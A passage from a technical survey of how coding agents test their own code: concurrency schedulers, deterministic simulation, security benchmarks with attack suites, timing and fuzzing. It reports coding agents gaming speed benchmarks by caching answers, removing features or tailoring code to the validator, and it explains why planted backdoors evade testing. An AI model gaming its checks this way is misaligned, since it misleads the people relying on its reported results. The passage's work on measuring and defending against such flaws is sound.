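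The method is slow and expensive. REINS used between 5.7 million and 153 million input tokens per variant, although about 90% were cheap rereads of stored text. It also did badly on bugs that required a variable to reach an unusual value through many small steps. Fast random schedulers sometimes triggered these bugs because they ran far more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest running the random schedulers first and using the agent to look for the bugs they miss.

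No tool found much more than half of the artificial bugs, partly because each program ran with a single input and some bugs needed different data. Controlling the threads does not help if the test never reaches the faulty code.

The results on real code are more persuasive. REINS found three previously unknown bugs in Mozilla's SpiderMonkey, a project of about 1.2 million lines, and three in NSPR, a Mozilla library that provides threads and other system services. Three of the six were atomicity violations, two were data races and one was a deadlock. Mozilla's developers confirmed and fixed the SpiderMonkey bugs. These results show that an agent can find concurrency bugs in a large, mature codebase if it has a scheduler to test its ideas.

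REINS covers only crashes, failed assertions and hangs, not errors that silently give wrong results, such as the lost update when no test checks the counter. An agent should therefore add assertions for what must hold in every interleaving before it spends hours exploring them.

### Simulating a whole system

Programs that run on several machines also have to deal with late or lost messages, failing disks and clocks that are out of sync. Deterministic simulation testing controls all of these by running the real code against a simulated network, disk and clock. A single random seed determines every delay and failure, so running the same code with the same seed repeats the same events.

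FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes how the database's developers simulate a whole cluster in a single-threaded process. Simulated time can pass faster than real time, typically by a factor of about ten. The developers estimate that they have run the equivalent of a trillion CPU-hours of simulation. TigerBeetle, another database, has a simulator that tests safety and liveness, focusing on how its machines reach agreement and recover from faults.

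Datadog, a monitoring company, describes using such simulators to build distributed systems with agents. Its engineers first compared each system response with that of a simple in-memory table. This caught basic errors but could not test behaviour that depended on timing, so they added deterministic simulation with injected faults. The simulator needed rules to check, and writing them led the team to formal specifications in TLA+. People designed the checks, and the agent revised its code against them. In a follow-up, Datadog removes the human from that loop so that agents can optimise the code by themselves, which makes any gap in the checks more serious.

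These companies are describing their own systems, without a comparison group, so their accounts do not show how many more bugs simulation finds than ordinary tests. Antithesis, which sells a simulation platform, acknowledges that simulated environments are complex to build, that not every system can be designed to suit one, and that even its own platform needs stand-ins for external services. A stand-in that never fails the way the real service does will hide the bugs that such a failure would cause. A simulator that runs everything in one thread can test different orders of messages and faults, but it cannot reveal a data race between threads that exist only in the deployed program.

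The simulated clock would be the main benefit for the download worker. The endless retry can run for a simulated hour in moments, so the agent can test that the worker gives up within an hour without waiting that long. The agent can also keep adding urgent jobs and check that an ordinary one still starts by its deadline. This test would expose the starved job as soon as the simulated deadline passed.

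## Security benchmarks that attack code which passes its functional tests

A hostile input is enough to make the download worker's file name escape its directory, with no special thread timing, but the agent's tests never include such an input. Several benchmarks now measure how often agents leave flaws like this in code that otherwise works.

The benchmarks share a basic design. The agent gets a description of what the code should do, usually with no mention of security. When it finishes, a grader runs two hidden test suites. The functional suite checks the requested behaviour with ordinary inputs. The security suite attacks the program, for example by uploading a hostile file, and checks whether the attack worked. The main score is the share of tasks where the code passes both suites, because a program that does nothing would pass the security suite.

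### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks covering seven languages and 24 types of weakness. Public records supplied 115 of the vulnerabilities, and security experts based the other 35 on flaws in their own companies' Java code. Each vulnerability became three tasks, in which the agent rewrites the affected functions (an average of 155 missing lines), the affected files (1,782 lines) or a larger part of the project (4,120 lines).

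Such tasks are hard to specify fairly, because a description can give away the fix or require the original flaw. The model Qwen3.8-Max drafted the specifications without seeing the fixes. A second agent and the experts then rewrote any clause that did not hold for both the vulnerable and the repaired code.

Many of the security tests that came with the public vulnerabilities only searched the source code for certain words, so a comment containing those words could pass them. The experts wrote new tests that attack the running program. As a control, Wu and colleagues pasted each fix into the vulnerable code as comments and dropped any task if the result passed its security tests.

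Six models attempted every task once, with up to 500 turns and no network access.

| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed both suites | Passed both suites in all three tasks for a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
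| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

Seventy-two percent of Claude Fable 5's working programs failed the security tests. It leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only two tasks, so the ranking of the two models means little. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no model wrote code that passed both the functional and security tests.

Larger tasks lowered every model's functional pass rate, but their effect on security was mixed. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the joint pass rate rose for three models and fell for three between the smallest and largest tasks, although they write that it stayed flat or rose for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, from 20.0% to 30.7%. A possible reason is that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the original design, including its flaw, while an agent writing a whole module chooses its own checks.

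### An importer that passes 14 functional tests

One task removed a Java class that exports and imports settings as an archive of files in YAML, a common text format. According to the specification, each file's text is "parsed as YAML into a mapping", with the details of parsing left to the agent.

Kimi-K3 read eleven other files, wrote a 207-line class and compiled the project. It noticed that the importer treated a corrupt archive as a successful import of zero settings, and fixed that. It submitted the class after all 33 of its own checks passed, and it also passed the 14 hidden functional tests.

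The flaw is in the call `new Yaml().load(text)`. By default, this YAML library lets a file specify a Java class and creates an object of that class. For some classes, creating an object has side effects, such as opening a file for writing, so anyone who can upload settings can trigger those effects on the server. The hidden security suite uploaded four hostile archives. Three of them created files on the server, and the fourth made the server contact another machine.

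Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's `SafeConstructor`, which rejects such class names, and passed both suites. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same choice as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code did not compile. Ordinary settings files contain no Java class names, so both kinds of parser handle them correctly. Kimi-K3's 33 checks did not reveal the flaw because none of them used a malicious file.

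### Which flaws agents avoid

Wu and colleagues grouped the weaknesses by the kind of defence they need. The table combines the results of all six models.

| Weakness family | Example | Vulnerabilities | Passed both suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | reading past the end of a buffer | 24 | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | writing outside the intended folder | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | running a user's text as a command | 40 | 23.9% |
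| Deserialisation | letting uploaded data choose which objects to create | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | showing one user another's records | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | accepting input that the program should reject | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | making a server fetch something the user may not reach | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | printing a password in a report | 8 | 0.7% |

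The last two rows are based on three successes in 126 attempts and one in 144. They cover only 15 vulnerabilities, so the exact rates are uncertain, but all six models did badly on both.

A memory-safety defence is often a local check that a careful programmer would add anyway. In the image library libheif, the agent had to write code that follows a list of references to other images. The attack used a file where that list was empty. Five models handled this case, but GPT-5.6 Sol read the first entry without checking that it existed, and the program crashed. Defences against information exposure depend on facts that may not be in the code, such as who will read a report.

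Taking more turns was not associated with better security. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns and had the highest joint pass rate, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many and had lower joint pass rates. For most models, secure and vulnerable solutions to tasks of the same size also took about the same number of turns. The agents chose when to end these runs, so the comparisons don't show what would happen if someone told an agent to spend 20 more turns attacking its own code.

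### Why other benchmarks report different rates

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests for real Python projects. A person originally wrote each feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The security tests come from those fixes, and the researchers revised any that would have accepted only one solution. With the agent program SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%.

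*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets 105 tasks in C and C++ projects. For each task, the agent gets the version of the project from just before a change that introduced a memory flaw. The grader replays one input that triggers the original flaw and runs Semgrep, a static analyser, to look for new ones. The best system produced correct code with no security finding for 23.8% of tasks. When the researchers checked 120 programs that Semgrep had flagged, about half were false alarms, but this had a limited effect on the scores because Semgrep's warnings disqualified only 4.9% of solutions overall.

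*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had models write complete web backends, the server programs behind websites and apps. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks, and security experts wrote the attacks. The best model in February 2025, o3-mini, wrote code that passed the functional tests and withstood the attacks on 35% of tasks. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) later reported 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It left out attacks that exhaust a server's resources, because those tests often failed code for behaviour that the task had never specified. It also introduced AutoBaxBench, a new set with 40 more applications.

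*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 307 tasks, each consisting only of a short description, with no existing code or fixed interface. A language model judges each security test from the code, its output and a record of which statements ran. Patir and colleagues use this record because output can hide a flaw. In their example, two programs return nothing when someone requests a forbidden file, but one tries to open the file first. The judge's verdicts agreed well with human labels, with an F1 score of about 0.9 out of 1.

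The table shows the system with the highest joint pass rate on each benchmark. The last column is the joint rate divided by the functional rate.

| Benchmark | Best system | Passed functional tests | Passed both suites | Share of working code that passed security checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 25% | 28% |
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 13% | 35% |
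| AutoBaxBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 36% | 43% |
| SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 24% | 51% |
| DualGauge, Python tasks | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 47% | 24% | 52% |
| BaxBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 74% |

Some of the differences have little to do with security. DualGauge's task descriptions don't specify the output format, and 14 of the 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues examined had output in the wrong format. Results also depend on the program around the model. OpenHands and Codex both used GPT-5.4, but OpenHands passed both suites on 9.5% of the Python tasks and Codex on 24.3%.

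The choice of tasks also lowers some scores. The Last Secure Code Benchmark, SusVibes and SecureVibeBench all use places where a person has already made a security mistake. For the public vulnerabilities, Wu and colleagues also favoured fixes that touched more code in larger projects. Some agents may have seen the vulnerable originals in training. The experts read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced published code together with its flaw. The 25% score therefore does not estimate how much of agents' everyday code is secure.

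The strength of a benchmark's attacks may matter most to how many programs it marks as insecure. Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write new attacks for BaxBench's applications, then ran the old and new attacks on the same programs. The new attacks marked more than twice as many programs as insecure. A manual audit of the 71 new security tests found only one unsound test, so false alarms explain little of the increase. But the new attacks missed 164 programs that the old ones had caught, mostly because the new ones did not check for passwords stored as plain text.

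### Security reminders in prompts

Wu and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional pass rate fell by only 1.5 points. The joint pass rate rose to 38.2% for GLM-5.3 and 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by about one point, which could be chance.

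They take the remaining failures as a sign that models lack knowledge of secure coding. The gain suggests that many of the original failures had a different cause. The added sentence contains no technical information, so GPT-5.6 Sol must already have known how to avoid the flaws that disappeared. But the reminder hardly helped with information exposure or request forgery.

In *BaxBench*, a general reminder to write secure code helped the three reasoning models but made little difference to the others. Naming the exact weaknesses to avoid further raised the share of programs that passed both the functional and security tests, but generally left fewer programs working.

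SusVibes's ordinary prompt included a general reminder, so its low scores already reflect that help. Zhao and colleagues also tried stronger hints with Claude 4 Sonnet. Naming the type of weakness raised the joint pass rate from 11.8% to 15.1%, a gain of about six tasks. Having the model choose likely weaknesses from a list raised it to 14.5% but lowered the functional pass rate from 57.0% to 50.0%. These results are weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Claude 4 Sonnet is an older model and the tasks are different, so the comparison doesn't show which form of reminder is best.

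A sentence about security in a prompt takes almost no effort to write and is worth including. It works better if it gives specific rules, such as "never write outside the downloads folder", because the agent can turn these into tests.

### Flaws copied from nearby code

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing flaws lead agents to write new ones. They made 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent has to write the same missing code. The tasks differ in whether similar code elsewhere in the project has the necessary safety check, such as a test that an index is within bounds. The grader builds the project and runs it on an input that triggers the known flaw.

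All five models did worse when similar code nearby was unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when that code was safe and 42% when it was unsafe. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across the models. The effect is probably smaller in everyday work, because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose places with closely similar code.

The effect was smaller in 96 backend tasks, where the existing code was separate applications that the agent did not need. Unsafe existing applications lowered the joint pass rate by 3.4 points on average, and safe ones raised it by 4.4. Flaws of a kind that could not occur in the new application caused little consistent change.

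In the C and C++ tasks, telling the agent to follow the project's style widened the gap between its results near safe code and near unsafe code, while warning it about existing bugs narrowed the gap. With a general security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt when the nearby code was safe, but in only 68% when it was unsafe. An agent working on an old project therefore needs more than a reminder. Fixing the existing flaws first also removes the bad examples.

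Sun and colleagues then asked three of the models whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs. The models identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. Without this question, the five models rarely warned the user, and three of them never did. Asking for a review takes little effort, but the experiment covered only vulnerable code, so it doesn't show how often the question would produce false alarms about safe code.

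### An attack replay is also a run

Testing can find the flaws in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, which detects every failure by running the program on a chosen input and checking the result. They write that a functional check "cannot catch these flaws", which is true of checks that use only ordinary inputs. Kimi-K3 could have caught the YAML flaw with a 34th check that uploaded a file naming a harmless Java class and confirmed that the importer rejected it.

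Most of these failures therefore show that nobody wrote the right check before the agent submitted its code. The escaping file name is the same kind of mistake, but the starved job is not, because no finite run can detect it.

Language models can write many of the missing checks. Von Arx and colleagues built a system that produced a new application's specification, functional tests and attacks in about two hours for less than four dollars. The system tries each attack on a vulnerable program and a repaired one, and keeps only the attacks that report a flaw in the first and none in the second. An agent could test its own attacks the same way, by temporarily removing the defence and confirming that the attack then succeeds.

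Testing with one hostile input is seldom enough. In nine of the ten failures to control input that Patir and colleagues examined, the program already had a guard that looked reasonable but missed the attack. For example, a guard that rejects paths starting with `../` would stop `../settings.conf` but not `reports/../../settings.conf`. The worker's tests should try both, along with absolute paths and encoded versions of each.

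### What a passed attack suite leaves open

If a program passes an attack suite, those attacks failed under the test conditions. A different attack may still succeed, as the new attacks on BaxBench's programs showed. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as an upper bound on security.

A simpler design can sometimes rule out a whole class of attacks. One task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark was to run a system command with a folder name from a user. Two models inserted the name into a shell command string, so a name containing a semicolon could start a second command. Four passed it as a separate argument, which no shell reads, so their code doesn't need to be tested against every harmful name. Similarly, the download worker could save each file under a number it generates and use the submitted name only as a label.

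Some attacks are easy to run but hard to judge, because nobody has stated who may do what. In a task based on LocalAI, a program that runs AI models on a user's own machine, the agent had to write a function that fetches the contents of an address, which could point to a local file. The original fix allowed only files inside the models folder, but the specification didn't mention that limit. All six models wrote code that would read any file the server could open.

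In another task, the tool syft included its settings in reports that users often publish, and one of the settings was a password. All six models formatted the password like the neighbouring settings, so it appeared in the reports. Claude Fable 5 ran the program, saw the section containing the password appear, and described this as the intended result. More runs would not have helped, because the agent was judging what it saw by the wrong rule.

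Failing an agent for breaking an unstated rule is easier to justify for the password than for the LocalAI folder. Most users would expect a tool to keep a password out of public reports, but another installation might reasonably allow more files. When the right rule is unclear, an agent should ask the user, or pick the stricter option and say so. Once the rule is explicit, a single run can show a violation.

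Other leaks violate a hyperproperty, so a test can detect them only by comparing runs, as with the login page's two error messages. A test can catch a program that prints a password directly by planting a unique password and searching the output for it. That search misses a secret revealed through the program's choice of message or the length of its reply.

Response times can leak information too. One SusVibes task was to write the password check for Django, a web framework. Password checks are deliberately slow to hinder guessing. When an account exists but has no usable password, the safe version does a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one. Claude 4 Sonnet's version gave the correct answer but returned it immediately, so an attacker could learn from the unusually fast reply that the account exists.

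A difference this large is easy to measure, but random variation can hide smaller ones. Suppose a secret changes the response time by 0.1 milliseconds, and ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. With 1,000 independent measurements of each case, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22 milliseconds, more than twice the size of the leak. It takes about 45,000 measurements of each case to reduce the standard error to a third of the leak. Measurements also can't prove that the difference is exactly zero. They can only show that it is probably below some limit on the machine that ran the test.

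A grader can avoid the noise in timing measurements by checking how the code works instead. Wu and colleagues found that one of SusVibes' Django tests checks whether the program calls a protective helper function. Such a test gives a clear result, but it could reject a different safe design, or accept code that calls the helper and still leaks through another path.

Backdoors are even harder to find by testing. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone adds on purpose and that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. Sun and colleagues studied accidental flaws and excluded planted ones from their experiments. If a trigger is one specific sequence of 16 random bytes, a tester who tries a billion random sequences a second for a century has about a one in 10²⁰ chance of hitting it. Someone who knows the type of flaw can write a test for an ordinary missing check, but to write a test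 for this backdoor they would have to know the trigger.

Reading the code gives an agent a better chance of finding a backdoor than running tests does. A coverage report lists the lines that no test has run, and the agent can try to work out why each one exists. This won't find a backdoor that uses only lines that also run in normal operation, so the agent should also trace how unusual inputs affect permissions, files and network connections. If it can't explain code that affects these, it should remove the code or ask a person to review it, even if every test passes.

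## Measurements of running time and memory

The download worker's quadratic scan gives the right answer on every input, so an agent that checks only answers will never notice it. The agent has to measure what the program costs, and then be clear about which of three claims the measurements support:

- This run was fast. For example, submitting these 1,000 names took 0.02 seconds.
- Every run up to a given size stays under a cap. For example, submitting any 1,000 names takes less than a second on this machine.
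- Cost grows no faster than a stated function. For example, submitting n names takes O(n log n) comparisons.

Timing a run in a sandbox shows whether that run was fast. One slow run can disprove a claim that the code always finishes within a certain time, but testing can confirm the claim only by covering every allowed input, and there are 141 trillion strings of just ten lowercase letters. Timings can't confirm a claim about how running time grows with input size, and they can refute it only once someone has specified its constants. The same limits apply to measurements of memory.

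### Why timings mislead

People use the timing of one run to predict the timing of others, but this is unreliable when the test uses small inputs. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recursive function that computes Fibonacci numbers. Replacing the recursion with a loop makes almost no difference for the third number, but for the fortieth the gain is about a million times larger.

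Caching can make code look faster than it will be in use. If a test times the same call five times and the program stores its first answer, four of the five timings measure a lookup. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) therefore rejects solutions that compute an answer once and reuse it across timing runs. Warming a program up before timing it is sometimes right, though. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) runs each group of web services for 90 seconds before measuring it, which makes sense for services that stay up for months. For a command that someone runs once a day, the cold start matters more.

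The machine that runs the code adds noise to the timings. For *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues took 740 optimisations by human experts from three benchmarks and timed each one three times on four types of cloud machine. On the benchmark SWE-Perf, the median optimisation changed the running time by 0.03%, while repeated results for the same optimisation typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. Only 11 of SWE-Perf's 140 tasks met the benchmark's own standard for a real speedup every time. On GSO, another of the benchmarks, the median optimisation cut running time by 54%, so a variation of a few percentage points rarely changed whether the code appeared faster or slower.

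Counting processor instructions instead of seconds removes much of this noise, and Yang and colleagues use it for that reason. But an instruction count leaves out the time a program spends waiting for a lock, a disk or a network.

### A pattern that passes small tests

The regular expression `^(a+)+$` accepts any string made up only of the letter "a". The inner `a+` matches a group of one or more letters, and the outer plus sign allows any number of groups. A string of n letters "a" followed by "!" doesn't match, but a backtracking engine, such as the one built into Python, rejects it only after trying every way to split the letters into groups.

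Three letters can split as aaa, aa–a, a–aa or a–a–a. With n letters, each of the n − 1 gaps either separates two groups or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits, and every one fails at the "!". The engine also tries stopping before the last letter, which roughly doubles the work. The table leaves out this extra work and assumes ten million splits a second.

| Letters before the "!" | Splits | Time |
|---|---|---|
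| 5 | 16 | under 2 microseconds |
| 20 | 524,288 | 0.05 seconds |
| 30 | 536,870,912 | 54 seconds |
| 40 | about 550 billion | 15 hours |

A test with a long input can also miss the problem, because the slow case needs a string that almost matches. A string of a hundred thousand "a"s with no "!" matches at once, because the first group matches them all and the string ends there.

An agent could easily add such a pattern while fixing the worker's path traversal bug. The pattern `^([a-z]+)+\.pdf$` blocks `../settings.conf`, but a name of forty letters with no extension would keep the main thread busy for hours. Removing the outer plus sign solves this without changing which names the pattern accepts, because after a failure the engine then tries at most one shorter group per letter. Some engines avoid the problem for every pattern by tracking all possible matches at once instead of backtracking.

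### Searching for slow inputs

Fuzzers usually look for crashes, but they can also look for inputs that make a program slow. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this called WEDGE, which works in three steps:

1. It runs the program on existing tests and picks two similar inputs with very different costs.
2. A language model compares how often each line ran and writes conditions that seem to make the program slow. WEDGE adds these to the code as extra branches.
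3. The fuzzer AFL++ favours inputs that reach new branches, so it keeps inputs that meet the conditions and builds on them.

One of their programs checks whether ax + by = c has a solution in non-negative whole numbers by trying values of x and y up to 10,000. With the largest allowed inputs, a = b = 100 and c = 10,000, it finishes almost at once because x = 0 and y = 100 is a solution. With a = b = 2 and c = 9,999, there is no solution because the left side is always even, and the program tries at least 12 million pairs before it stops. An input generator that only makes the numbers bigger would miss this slow case.

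Yang and colleagues tested WEDGE on 33,020 C++ programs from programming contests. Compared with the contests' own tests, its inputs slowed the programs by a factor of 363 on average, but the median was only 1.65, so a minority of programs had very slow cases that the usual tests missed. For AFL++ without the added conditions, the average was 30 and the median was about 1.

They also tried the slow inputs in a loop where a model rewrites a program using measurements of the previous version. GPT-4o cut running time by 15.7% with no measurements, 22.6% with measurements from the ordinary tests and 26.5% with measurements from WEDGE's inputs. The corresponding cuts for DeepSeek V3 were 6.8%, 12.3% and 19.0%. Both models date from 2024 and the programs were short, so the gain for a current agent in a large project could be quite different.

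An hour of fuzzing that finds no slow input does not prove that the code always stays under its time cap, particularly if a slow case would need a larger input than the fuzzer can make.

### Estimating how cost grows

Another approach is to run a program on inputs of many sizes and see which curve fits the measurements. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) does this for Python functions. Its tool enlarges the inputs in several ways, measures time and memory, and fits a curve for each common growth class, such as n, n log n or n². It picks the class with the smallest error, with some preference for simpler ones. Its choices matched human labels on 84% of a sample for time and 82% for memory.

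Chambon and colleagues call the result an empirical estimate, not a proof. It can easily be wrong if the range of input sizes is unsuitable. For example, if a program needs 1000n + n² steps for an input of size n, the squared term is only 9% of the total at n = 100, so the growth looks linear. At n = 100,000, the squared term is 99% of the total.

The benchmark also tests whether models can write code whose running time or memory use grows at a requested rate. The best scores were 6.5% for time and 5.6% for memory. DeepSeek R1 scored 4.8% for time, even though it solves over 70% of ordinary contest problems. These models are from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

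### Speeding up real repositories

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects 102 optimisations that expert developers made in ten open-source projects. An agent gets the code from before the change and a script that measures its speed. It succeeds if its version still gives correct results and runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's. Every model in the original tests scored below 5%. GSO (2025) later reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* now lists 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.2% for GPT-5.5, and stronger models have come out since.

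SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks from nine Python projects and measures speed separately from the tests for correctness. For each task, Ma and colleagues divide the agent's speedup by the expert's, then take the harmonic mean over all tasks. The highest-scoring model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* lists a score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3.

The score of 0.225 is a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the worst results, so it can be far below an agent's typical result. Chen and colleagues found that the median ratio of Claude Opus 4.5's speedup to the expert's was 0.986. If an agent matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the last, its score would be 498/(497 + 1000), or about 0.33. In the eight submissions that Chen and colleagues examined, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. The score is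 reasonable for someone worried about rare disasters, but it is a poor measure of typical work.

Measured speed is also easy to game. Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare agents' GSO patches with experts' patches and checked hundreds of its findings by hand. About 30% of attempts gamed the measurement, for example by storing answers between calls or removing features, and 18% did so and still passed the correctness tests. The requirement to reach 95% of the expert's speed filtered out many of these.

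In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour on 12 tasks with deliberately slow code. In one case the agent worked out how the validator ran the program, then tailored the code to it. Whether this is cheating depends on the program's purpose, since tuning a program for the data it will really receive is ordinary engineering. Cui and colleagues therefore suggest changing the workload and checking that the program is still faster. An agent can run the same check by setting some inputs aside and not looking at them until it has finished.

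They also found that agents tend to stop too early. In a small experiment with two tasks, an agent wrote notes on what it had tried, and a fresh session continued from its code. The second session improved speed in all eight trials, by 2% to 148%.

### Profilers in the agent's loop

A profiler records where a program spends its time. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one that takes 100 snapshots a second of the running functions, and a model condenses these into a short list of the slowest places in the code. After each submission, the system rebuilds the code, runs the affected tests, profiles the new version and prompts the agent to continue. It allows up to five submissions and keeps the fastest correct one.

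With GPT-5.1, PerfAgent matched the expert on 39.2% of GSO tasks, compared with 19.6% for OpenHands, an ordinary agent program. On a 100-task version of SWE-fficiency, the shares were 74% and 26%. PerfAgent also beat the best of five ordinary attempts at a lower cost, so the gain did not come just from more tries. But the two programs differ in several ways, and PerfAgent's extra rounds and tests may account for part of the gain.

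In one task, the profiler helped the agent speed up text replacement in NumPy, a numerical library. Python's standard profiler measures only Python code, but 80% of the time was spent creating objects in the underlying C code. The agent began with shortcuts in Python, then used the new profile to write a dedicated C routine. The final code ran 5.87 times as fast as the original.

### Deriving a bound from the code

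Static cost analysis reads the code and derives a limit on its cost for every input. One form is amortised resource analysis, which spreads the cost of an expensive call over the cheap calls that led to it. Consider a log that collects events and writes them out in batches:

```
record(event):
    push event onto buffer           # 1 step

flush():
    while buffer is not empty:
        pop one event and write it   # 1 step per event
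```

After m calls to `record`, one `flush` can take m steps. Multiplying that worst case by m flushes gives a bound of m², which is far too high, because the program writes each event only once.

We can get a better bound by giving each event in the buffer a credit of q steps and charging r steps for each call to `record`. The charge must cover the call's own step and the new event's credit, so r ≥ 1 + q. Each pass through the loop in `flush` uses one event's credit to cover one step, so q ≥ 1. The smallest solution is q = 1 and r = 2. Starting from an empty buffer, any sequence of calls that records m events therefore takes at most 2m steps, not counting a small fixed overhead for each call to `flush`.

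A tool such as Resource Aware ML derives inequalities like these from a program's code and uses a solver to find the numbers. The credit is similar to a ranking function, but it limits total resource use as well as showing that the loop ends.

The bound depends on how much work the tool assumes each operation takes. If it counts a regular-expression match as one step, it will approve the file-name pattern that takes hours. The tool also counts steps rather than seconds, and it may fail to find a bound for efficient code. A bound is easier to find when the design is simple. For example, if the download worker gives up after five fetches of at most ten seconds each, the fetching for one job takes at most 50 seconds, apart from small overheads.

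WEDGE and PerfAgent give models measurements, not derived bounds, so their results don't show whether a static cost analyser would help an agent.

### Faults that need time or load

Some programs are fast in every short test but fail after a month or on the first busy day. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on performance problems that appear under heavy traffic. They added known performance faults to seven applications, each made of several services that call one another, and measured the average response time under mixed traffic. The best of nine combinations of model and agent program recovered 42.0% of the lost speed. Nearly half of the attempts that scored zero were correct changes that made no measurable difference.

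In one task, every request had to hold the same lock while it read five values from a cache. An agent looked at the reads, called them "cheap" and left them alone. Each read was fast by itself, but under load the requests queued for the lock, and responses took 141 times as long as in the original system. The agents could have run the traffic script, but the instructions didn't tell them to measure anything. One combination's average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7 with a profiling tool, though Zhang and colleagues ran it only once.

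If each request holds a shared lock for 2 milliseconds, the system can handle at most 500 requests a second, however many processors it has. It can keep up with 400 requests a second, but at 600 the queue grows by 100 requests every second, and after a minute a new request waits 12 seconds. The worker's job queue has no maximum length, so if jobs arrive faster than the workers finish them, waiting time and memory use keep growing. A limit on the queue's length forces the program to refuse or delay new jobs, and an agent can test whether it does so.

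Connection leaks are harder to notice. Suppose a program has 20 database connections and fails to return one whenever a request ends in an error. If one request in a thousand fails, the program runs out of connections after about 20,000 requests, and later requests that need one wait. A test of 100 successful requests loses no connections, so it can't reveal the leak.

A memory leak works the same way. The worker's `seen` list never drops a name. At 100 bytes a name and a million jobs a day, it grows by 100 megabytes a day and fills 4 gigabytes in 40 days. Automatic memory management doesn't free the names, because the program can still reach them.

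GSO and SWE-fficiency score only speed and correctness, and Zhang and colleagues measure response times over short periods. A patch with a slow memory leak could get full marks on any of these tests, so their scores don't measure how well agents find such faults.

An agent can make many of these failures appear sooner by lowering the limits. With two connections instead of 20, three failing requests are enough to show that connections are not being returned. To look for a leak, it can repeat the same work a thousand times and check whether memory levels off. Steady growth needs explaining, though the cause may only be a cache that is still filling up. Memory that levels off is weaker evidence, because the leak may be on a code path that the repeated work never takes.

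## Experiments that add a fuzzer or a static analyser to the agent's loop

An agent that tests its own code tries only the inputs it thinks of. A fuzzer automatically generates inputs the agent may not have thought of, and a static analyser infers how the code could behave without running it. Both produce text that an agent can act on, so they are easy to add to its loop. Showing that they improve the code is harder, because an agent can make a warning disappear while leaving the fault in place.

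### How a fuzzer reaches a memory error

The invented function below copies a name out of a network packet:

```
parse(data, size):              # size = number of bytes in data
    if size < 5: return
    if data[0] != 'P': return
    if data[1] != 'A': return
    if data[2] != 'C': return
    if data[3] != 'K': return
    n = data[4]                 # one byte, so 0 to 255
    name = an array of 64 bytes
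    i = 0
    while i < n:
        name[i] = data[5 + i]
        i = i + 1
```

It has two faults. When n is above 64, the loop writes past the end of `name`. When fewer than n bytes follow the first five, it reads past the end of `data`. A coverage-guided fuzzer looks for such faults in five steps:

1. Someone writes a fuzzing harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into a call. Here it passes the bytes and their number to `parse`.
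2. The fuzzer starts from example inputs called seeds, such as eight zero bytes.
3. It mutates them by flipping bits, changing or inserting bytes, or joining two inputs.
4. Extra code from the compiler records which branches each run takes. If an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further.
5. The fuzzer saves every input that makes the program crash or hang.

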